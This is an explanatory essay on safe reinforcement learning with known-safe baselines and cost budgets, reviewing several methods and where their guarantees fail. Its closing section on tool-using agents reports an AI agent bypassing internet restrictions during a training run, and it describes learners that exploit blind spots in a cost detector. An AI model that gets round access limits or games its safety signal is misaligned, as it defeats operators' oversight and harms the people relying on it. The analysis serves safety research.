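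When the robot turns onto the first ledge, the running total is 0 and the expected future cost is 0.05, so the turn is within a budget of 0.1. If the robot gets across, the running total is still 0, so the turn onto the second ledge also passes, and the same holds for the other eight. Each test is correct when the robot makes it, but even with a perfect model and only careful steps, the chance of a fall over all ten ledges is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 per cent, which is four times the budget.

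The running total includes harm that happened but not risks that the robot took and survived, and the proof does not account for this difference. For episodes in which the baseline takes over, the proof bounds the expected cost by the value that passed the preceding test. That value is an average over all outcomes of the last action, but the baseline tends to take over after unlucky ones. The bound holds if the environment has no randomness and nearly holds if costs come in many small amounts that average out within an episode, but it can fail badly when harm is rare and severe.

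A designer could repair the rule by counting each risk against the budget when the agent takes it, whether or not harm follows. Each turn onto a ledge would use 0.05, so the robot could attempt at most two. By the performance difference lemma, limiting the sum of these risks does limit the expected cost. The repaired rule would give the agent less freedom than the one Wendl and colleagues tested.

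The proof also assumes that once the baseline takes over, it keeps control until the episode ends. The printed algorithm instead repeats the test at every step, so an implementation that follows it exactly could return control to the learner in the middle of a recovery.

### From simulation to a race car

In their main comparison, Wendl and colleagues tested whether SOOPER stays within its cost limits on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a car that steers around obstacles. They trained each baseline in a simulator with altered physics, such as a different pole length or weaker motors, and then let the agent continue learning under the true physics. SAILR and two general methods for constrained problems started from the same baselines. The researchers ran each method five times on each task and estimated costs from batches of 128 episodes. SOOPER was the only method that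 stayed within the cost limit on all five tasks. Where another method also met the limit, SOOPER's reward was at least as high.

Three further experiments changed the source of the baseline or the kind of observation:

- **Images.** The agent had to swing up a pole on a cart from three small greyscale pictures at a time. It stayed within the limit and came close to the best possible reward. Its model worked on the output of an image-processing network that the researchers had trained beforehand.
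- **Old data.** The researchers trained a cautious baseline on 2 million recorded steps of a navigation task, without a simulator. Starting from it, SOOPER outperformed the other methods and met the limit throughout.
- **A real car.** A remote-controlled race car, with 60 control decisions per second, had to reach a target behind three tyres. A collision cost more the faster the car was moving. The baseline came from a simulator based on the physics of the car. Over five runs, SOOPER's final reward was about twice the baseline's, and the average cost stayed within the limit during training.

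A second race car experiment used a baseline trained on 25,000 real steps, about ten minutes of driving, and the car again improved while meeting the limit. These steps came from the policy trained in the simulator, so the second experiment also depended on the simulator.

A baseline that can do part of the task helps with learning as well as safety. In one test, the agent had to reach a target half as wide as the one its baseline had trained on. Agents that used the baseline only for safety and learned the task from scratch failed within 200 episodes. An agent that started from the trained policy but fell back on simple braking was safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

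The proofs assume additive Gaussian noise, but SOOPER still met the limits when the researchers instead disturbed every action by a random amount of up to 0.25, on a scale from $-1$ to 1. The disturbance had little effect on reward. On a harder navigation task, SOOPER reached similar final rewards from each of three baselines of differing caution.

### What the agent has to know about cost

The main proofs assume the immediate cost is known, so the agent knows how harmful each state and action would be, even though it may not know where an action leads. An agent that has to discover what is dangerous doesn't have this information. The implementation learns both the cost function and the reward from data, so the experiments cover a harder problem than the theorems.

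In an appendix, Wendl and colleagues outline how to extend the proofs to a cost that the agent also learns, by fitting a model to it and using the upper end of the model's plausible range. This requires the cost to vary smoothly, so that a reading in one place limits what the cost can be nearby. In their navigation tasks, however, the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard zone. A smooth model trained only on the safe side of that edge would be fitted entirely to zeros and could confidently predict another zero just across it. The same problem arises when a robot's only signal about a drop is a flag that records falls.

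All the limits apply to expected cost, so the race car may still hit a tyre in individual runs. Each episode also starts from a reset, so a real car would have to be drivable again after every episode. The open problems Wendl and colleagues name are limiting the probability of entering particular states and learning from one continuous run without resets.

### Learning the filter without a baseline

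SOOPER needs a safe policy before it starts. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, a method that needs only some initial data from the environment and a definition of failure, such as a pole that tilts too far. Dyna-SAuR learns a model from the data and then trains a safety filter entirely inside the model.

A step counts as a failure if the robot enters a failure state or takes an action whose outcome the model can't predict with enough confidence. In training, the filter receives a reward of 1 for each step without a failure. A failure ends the simulated episode with a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, as large as the total discounted reward for never failing. The filter can therefore score well only by keeping the robot where the model is reliable and predicts safety.

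In each state the filter outputs a vector $u$ of length at most 1, which divides the possible actions into permitted and forbidden ones. The direction of $u$ determines which side is permitted, and its length determines how large the forbidden side is. For a cart whose only action is a force between $-1$ and 1, $u = 0.25$ permits any force above $-0.5$, which is three quarters of the range, and $u = 0.75$ permits only forces above 0.5. If a proposed force is forbidden, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted one. A penalty on the length of $u$ keeps the filter from forbidding more actions than necessary.

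Once the filter passes a test in the model, the learner trains behind it and collects real data. These data improve the model and extend the region where its uncertainty is low, so the next filter can permit more actions. Both the filter and the learner then start from scratch.

Eisele and colleagues ran Dyna-SAuR ten times on each of two simulated tasks: a cart that had to carry an upright pole to a goal, and a two-legged walker with 17 state variables. On the cart task, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per run during training and earned more reward than the two other safe methods. On the walker, it earned about as much as the better of those two. In both tasks, it had at least a hundred times fewer failures than any comparison method. A model-based learner with no safety mechanism earned more reward than Dyna-SAuR in both tasks.

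The counts exclude failures during the collection of the initial data. For a fair comparison, the researchers let the two other safe methods practise for the same number of steps before counting their failures. An operator with a real robot would have to obtain the initial data, and running a baseline policy is one way to do so. The evidence for the filter's safety is also experimental, and a confident but wrong model would cause errors in the filter, as it would in SOOPER.

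On the cart task, the initial data lay far from the goal, and the confident region grew until it included the goal. The walker stayed safe, but its region grew much less and its reward levelled off, so the deadlock was only partly resolved. The learner's stated objective contains only reward, with no bonus for visiting the edge of the confident region. Eisele and colleagues conclude that the method is still limited in how efficiently it expands the region in high-dimensional problems.

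## When the baseline or the cost signal is wrong

The guarantees in the earlier sections depend on the baseline being as safe as the designer believes and on the recorded cost including the harm that people want to avoid. The learning algorithms mostly do not test these assumptions, so somebody has to establish them separately, often with weaker evidence than a reader of the theorems would expect.

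### Where a safe baseline comes from

| Source of the baseline | Evidence that it is safe | How the evidence can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller | An engineer's analysis of the machine and its record in service | The load, floor or motors differ from those in the analysis |
| Human demonstrations | Episodes in which a person avoided harm | The imitator drifts into states that the person never entered |
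| Simulator | Any number of simulated episodes, including failures | The real machine differs from the simulated one by more than the designer allowed for |
| Offline data | Costs logged while some other policy acted | The log lacks dangerous states, or conditions have changed since |
| Guide trained on cost alone | Safe behaviour in a practice task | Danger in the real task depends on something missing from the practice task |

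An imitator can fail even if the person it copies never did. If it makes a move the person would not make in 1 per cent of steps, it has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one such move in 100 steps. That move may take it somewhere the person never went, so it has no example of how to recover.

Wendl and colleagues describe a precise way to state simulator evidence that a baseline is safe. The designer specifies how far the real machine's next state may differ from the simulator's prediction, for every state and action. The baseline must then meet the budget in every environment within that range. A wider range makes the evidence more robust but the baseline more conservative, and if the range is too wide, there may be no policy that qualifies. If it is too narrow, the evidence doesn't apply to the real machine, however many episodes are simulated. The same problem affects simulators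 learned from data, such as the one in *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robots that follow written instructions on imagined episodes to avoid risky practice in the real world.

Offline data provide less direct evidence. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies policies learned from a fixed set of episodes that another policy produced. Such a policy has never acted, so its cost is an estimate. An operator who adopts it as a baseline first tests it in real episodes. It may act arbitrarily in states missing from the log, just as the estimated baseline for SPIBB acts at random in such states.

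### A guide trained on cost alone

A designer may need a baseline before knowing what task the robot will do. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, propose training one without a task reward. Their method, SaGui, trains a guide in a simulator or laboratory where violations are acceptable. The guide observes the cost and earns a reward for the distance it covers at each step, so it learns to move widely while staying within the cost limit. Once the task is known, the guide serves as the baseline for a new learner, which earns a bonus for choosing actions the guide would likely choose. The bonus is weighted heavily while the learner is unsafe and fades as the learner becomes safe.

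The practice task can leave out details of the real one, such as the position of the goal. Let $\Xi(s)$ be what remains of a real state $s$ in the practice task. The researchers assume that

$$\Xi(s_1)=\Xi(s_2)\;\Rightarrow\; Q_c^{\pi}(s_1,a)=Q_c^{\pi}(s_2,a)$$

for every action $a$ and every policy $\pi$. Two situations that look the same in practice must therefore be equally dangerous in reality. Under this assumption, any policy that is safe in the practice task is safe in the real one. The assumption is plausible for a robot that has to avoid a hazard on its way to different goals, because moving the goal doesn't make the hazard more dangerous. It fails if the real task includes carrying a heavy load and the practice task doesn't represent loads. A loaded and an unloaded robot then look the same to the guide, although the loaded one takes longer to stop.

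Yang, Simão and colleagues tested SaGui on three simulated navigation tasks, with ten runs each. In the best version, the learner starts every episode and the guide takes over after the first recorded cost. This was the only method that stayed safe throughout training on all three tasks. A version that gradually reduced the guide's share of control was unsafe on the two harder tasks. The researchers also started two standard methods from a pre-trained policy, without a guide to fall back on. This did not make them safer and may have made them worse, perhaps because a policy trained for one reward adapts badly to another. A safe policy that the learner overwrites therefore gives much less protection than one that stays available. The comparison leaves out violations during the guide's training, which is reasonable only if the practice environment is harmless.

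### When the fallback comes too late

Handing control to the guide after the first recorded cost works when the worst harm is still to come. In SaGui's test tasks, each unsafe interaction costs 1, and the robot can have many in one episode. In the earlier example, the robot enters a forbidden zone with probability 0.05 and leaves after ten steps, so the expected cost is 0.5. If the guide takes over after the first step in the zone and needs one more to leave, the expected cost falls to 0.1, but the probability of entering the zone is still 0.05. At the ledge, the first recorded cost is the fall, which ends the episode before the guide can act, so the fast step's risk stays at 0.2.

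A rule that looks ahead can also be late. Suppose a cart rolls towards a drop at 2 metres per second, and its baseline brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{2^2}{2\times 2} = 1 \text{ metre},$$

so a rule that hands over control 1.2 metres from the edge keeps the cart safe. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the cart needs 2 metres. The baseline brakes as hard as it can, and the cart still goes over the edge at about 1.3 metres per second. By the time of the handover, no action could have saved it.

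Nobody could have seen this danger in the baseline's record, because each episode starts with the cart standing still and a controller that only brakes leaves it there. It could complete a thousand episodes on the wet floor without a failure, and the operator would still know nothing about its stopping distance. To test recovery, the operator has to start the baseline in the kinds of states where the learner might hand over control. For the cart, this means rolling it at 2 metres per second, far from any drop, and measuring how far it travels before the baseline stops it.

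The published methods differ in how well the baseline must be able to recover. SAILR needs a baseline that is safe from the usual starting state, but then its critic must predict that braking fails near the edge of a wet floor. SOOPER assumes that, in every state, the baseline's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy. Wendl and colleagues note that other methods make stronger assumptions, such as an emergency stop that works in every state or a manual reset after every step. Planning has a similar weakness. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that the preconditions of a valid plan may stop holding while the robot carries it out.

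### Measuring the baseline's own cost

The agent needs to know the baseline's cost to calculate the slack, even if the baseline is safe in every relevant state. If the cost is a failure flag, the rule of three gives an upper limit on it. With a budget of 0.1, 30 clean episodes leave a slack of about 0.005, and 300 leave about 0.09. The agent may therefore have to run a perfectly safe baseline hundreds of times before it can explore much.

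Liu and colleagues add a measuring phase to OptPess-LP for this case. The agent runs the baseline and keeps an average cost $\hat J_c(\pi_0)$ with an error margin $m$. It stops once

$$d - \hat J_c(\pi_0) \ge 3m,$$

and then uses $\hat J_c(\pi_0)+m$ as the baseline's cost. If the true cost is within $m$ of the average, this figure can't be above the midpoint between the true cost and the budget. At least half of the real slack is left, so the leading term of the regret bound at most doubles.

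Their formula for the margin appears to be too small. It shrinks as episodes get longer, although the total cost of a longer episode can vary more. If the total always lies between 0 and $H$, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$m = H\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

after $n$ episodes, with the factor $K$ covering repeated checks. In the earlier four-state example, with a slack of 0.5, the printed formula limits the measuring phase to about 250 episodes and the corrected one to about 16,000. Either is short compared with the 4.8 million episodes that OptPess-LP spends on the baseline anyway.

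If the baseline's true cost is at or above the safety budget, the agent has no slack for exploration and keeps running the baseline until the episodes run out, unless its cost estimate is unusually wrong. If the true cost is above the budget, each of those episodes exceeds the budget too, and measuring the cost doesn't prevent this.

### Learning from a baseline that breaks the limit

A baseline that exceeds the budget may still be useful for learning the task. Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, present a method called SPACE for this situation. Each update has three steps:

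1. The agent makes a small change to its policy that should increase reward.
2. It moves the policy into a region around the baseline, with the size of the region set by a permitted divergence $D$.
3. It moves the policy to the nearest one whose predicted cost is within the budget.

The region starts small. When cost rises or reward falls from one update to the next, the agent enlarges it by

$$v\,\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big)^2,$$

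where $v$ is a constant. With $v = 1$, a budget of 0.1 and a current cost of 0.3, the permitted divergence grows by 0.04. If the baseline is over budget, a small region around it may contain no safe policy, and enlarging it solves this problem. But the rule is the same for a safe baseline. If the learner has strayed and its cost is rising, SPACE loosens the tie to the safe baseline, and the printed rule never tightens it again. Only the third step then holds the cost down, and it predicts cost from the states the current policy visits, so it has the same blind spot as constrained policy optimization. The convergence theorem covers a simplified problem with fixed regions and doesn't guarantee safety during training.

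The experiments covered five tasks, with five runs each. One agent controlled traffic lights, and another learned to drive on a race track from a human player's recorded driving. Some baselines had almost no cost, some were near the limit and others were above it. SPACE was the only method to meet the limits on every task, and it reached them at least twice as fast as the others. On average it had a tenth as many violations and earned 40 per cent more reward. In a comparison of baselines on two tasks, the one over the limit sped up reward learning at first, while the one with almost no cost helped more later. Letting the region grow more than doubled the reward on one task.

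SPACE can therefore learn from a flawed baseline, but the learner can exceed the safety limit before it learns to meet it. If the limit has to hold from the first episode, the operator still needs a baseline that meets it.

### When friction, mass or gravity changes

The cart on the wet floor would be safer if it noticed the change in braking. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, develop a method that estimates such changes while the agent acts. It predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions learned beforehand,

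$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{i} b_i\, g_i(s_t,a_t),$$

and chooses the weights $b_i$ that best fit recent steps. Recalculating a few weights is fast, so the agent doesn't have to retrain a network when the floor gets slippery. The policy also receives the weights as an input.

When the robot is close to danger, a shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead. It scores each action by taking the predicted distance to the hazard and subtracting an error margin twice, because the predicted positions of the robot and the hazard may both be wrong. The shield sets this margin by conformal prediction from recent errors. If an action would leave the robot 0.3 metres from a hazard and the margin is 0.1, the score is 0.1 and the action passes. With a margin of 0.2, the score is $-0.1$ and the shield rejects it. If every sampled action fails, the robot takes the one with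 the highest score, since the method has no baseline to fall back on.

Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most

$$\delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that a prediction error exceeds the margin, and $\bar\epsilon$ accounts for steps at which the robot has no safe action. With their setting of $\delta = 0.02$, the bound allows 20 violations in 1,000 steps even if a safe action is always available. If $\bar\epsilon$ is 0.05, it allows 69. The theorem doesn't limit $\bar\epsilon$, and at 1 the bound is uninformative. The shield usually looks only one or two steps ahead, so a fast cart could reach a point where no action is safe before the shield detects a problem.

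The researchers trained two simulated robots on four tasks each, varying gravity, friction, mass and two other properties between episodes, with values from 0.3 to 1.7. They then tested three trained policies per method with values outside that range, from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and with more obstacles. The full method kept a good balance of reward and safety on all tasks. Some of the older methods used for comparison had few violations but earned little reward, and others became erratic, even though the researchers gave the comparison methods the true values of the hidden properties. The shield increased running time by 5 to 45 per cent.

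The robots could already calculate their distance to a hazard, so the tests covered changing dynamics but not an unknown cost. The prediction functions came from a million earlier steps by an ordinary trained policy, and the results leave out that policy's violations. Kwon and colleagues warn that people could become falsely confident if they trust the guarantees outside these conditions, and recommend using the shield as only one layer of protection.

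### Harm that the cost signal leaves out

Let $u(s,a)$ be harm that nobody records. The total expected harm of a policy is

$$J_c(\pi) + J_u(\pi),$$

and a guarantee that $J_c(\pi)\le d$ does not restrict the second term. Suppose the robot finds a new route through a workshop. It never falls there, but it knocks into somebody in 30 per cent of episodes, and the cost signal records only falls. After 300 trips, the pessimistic estimate of its cost is about 0.01. This is a correct statement about falls. More data make the agent more confident that the route meets the budget, and raising the degree of pessimism only delays this, because the margin covers uncertainty about the recorded cost.

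The costs used in experiments can be too narrow to capture unsafe behavior. In the race track task for SPACE, the cost counts how often the car brakes, so a car that leaves the track without braking still meets the limit. *SafeDojo* counts an episode as a safe success if the robot completes its task without a collision cost, even if it spills boiling water along the way without hitting anything.

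Staying near the baseline gives some protection against unrecorded harm. People may have chosen the detour for reasons they never included in the cost function, such as keeping the robot out of the workshop. If the learner departs from the baseline with probability at most 0.001 at each of 100 steps, it follows the baseline exactly in at least 90 per cent of episodes. Any harm that is at most 1 per episode can then rise by no more than 0.1 on average, whether or not anybody records it. A cost critic gives no such protection, because it allows any departure with a low predicted cost. However, a learner that stays this close to its baseline can't improve much.

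### Costs that arrive late or contain errors

Some harm appears only after a delay. Suppose a fast step damages the robot's joint with probability 0.2, and the damage shows up 50 episodes later. If the agent takes 29 fast steps in fewer than 50 episodes, it will have seen no damage, and the usual calculation will put the risk per step below 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. But about six of those steps have probably caused damage that hasn't shown up yet. If the designer knows the longest possible delay, the agent can leave each fast step out of the count until that much time has passed. It should also limit how many fast steps it takes while waiting.

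Delays in the cost signal within an episode cause different errors. Discounting gives a late cost less weight, and a fallback rule that adds up recorded costs, as SOOPER's does, leaves out harm that has begun but has not yet been recorded. A critic can predict the missing cost only if the state contains information that indicates it is coming.

Errors in a learned cost can also add up. If the cost model underestimates each step by 0.001, the total over 100 steps is too low by 0.1, which is the robot's whole budget. If instead a detector misses one fall in five, and does so at the same rate for every policy, a recorded cost of 0.1 means a true cost of 0.125. Lowering the limit on the recorded cost to 0.08 restores the intended limit of 0.1 on the true cost.

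The correction fails if the learner can change the miss rate. A camera might see every fall on the left of the ledge and none on the right. If four fifths of the falls in the original data happened on the left, the camera's measured miss rate is 20 per cent. A learner that tries both sides will settle on fast steps on the right, because they never produce a recorded cost. Its recorded cost is then zero, but its true risk is 0.2. This resembles the robot choosing the luckiest of ten crossings, except that more trials on the right won't correct the estimate. Somebody has to check the detector against independent observations of the new policy.

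### Agents that act through tools

Researchers have started to apply constrained decision processes to language models. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats writing as a sequence of decisions, each of which adds a word or part of a word, and learns the constraints from demonstrations. *Physical AI* reports that SafeVLA, a method for robots that act on images and written instructions, uses a budget on expected cost. An agent that can run commands, send messages or change databases poses a further difficulty because its actions affect systems the training program may not control.

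For example, most of the proofs assume that episodes are independent trials from the same start. An operator can restore a test computer to its earlier state but can't unsend an email, so the assumption fails when an episode has effects that a reset can't undo.

It is also hard to certify that a baseline is safe. Doing nothing is usually safe at the start of a task, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. An older model with a good record could also serve as the baseline. Three thousand runs without a failure would show that its failure rate is below 0.1 per cent, but at that rate 100,000 training episodes would still contain about 100 failures. The record is also weak evidence of how safe the model would be with new tools or longer tasks.

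The cost signal may be the weakest of the three. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Users saw new kinds of failure that the existing evaluations had missed, and the company paused access. OpenAI then built new evaluations from these failures and began to monitor whole sequences of actions. It found that the model behaved more safely in use after being improved on these evaluations. This is the company's own account, and it could build the new evaluations only after the failures had occurred.

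OpenAI also argues that a safety check must assess what a sequence of actions is working towards, as well as whether each action is allowed. The robot with ten ledges on its route had the same problem on a smaller scale, because every turn passed the test but the risks added up.

Even a complete and correct cost signal can't prevent the first unsafe act during training, because the agent is penalised only after it has acted. The penalty can only discourage the agent from repeating the act. In September 2026, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models after an incident in a training run. The reward signal already penalised the behaviour involved, according to the company's report as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

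Preventing harm requires something that acts before it happens, such as a fallback rule or a limit on what the agent can access. Restricted permissions are perhaps the closest equivalent to a known-safe baseline here. An agent that can only read a copy of a database can't damage the original. This protection holds in every state and doesn't depend on the agent's cost estimates, but it does depend on the restrictions working. Operators can test the restrictions before training begins, though passing a test rules out only the workarounds someone thought to try.
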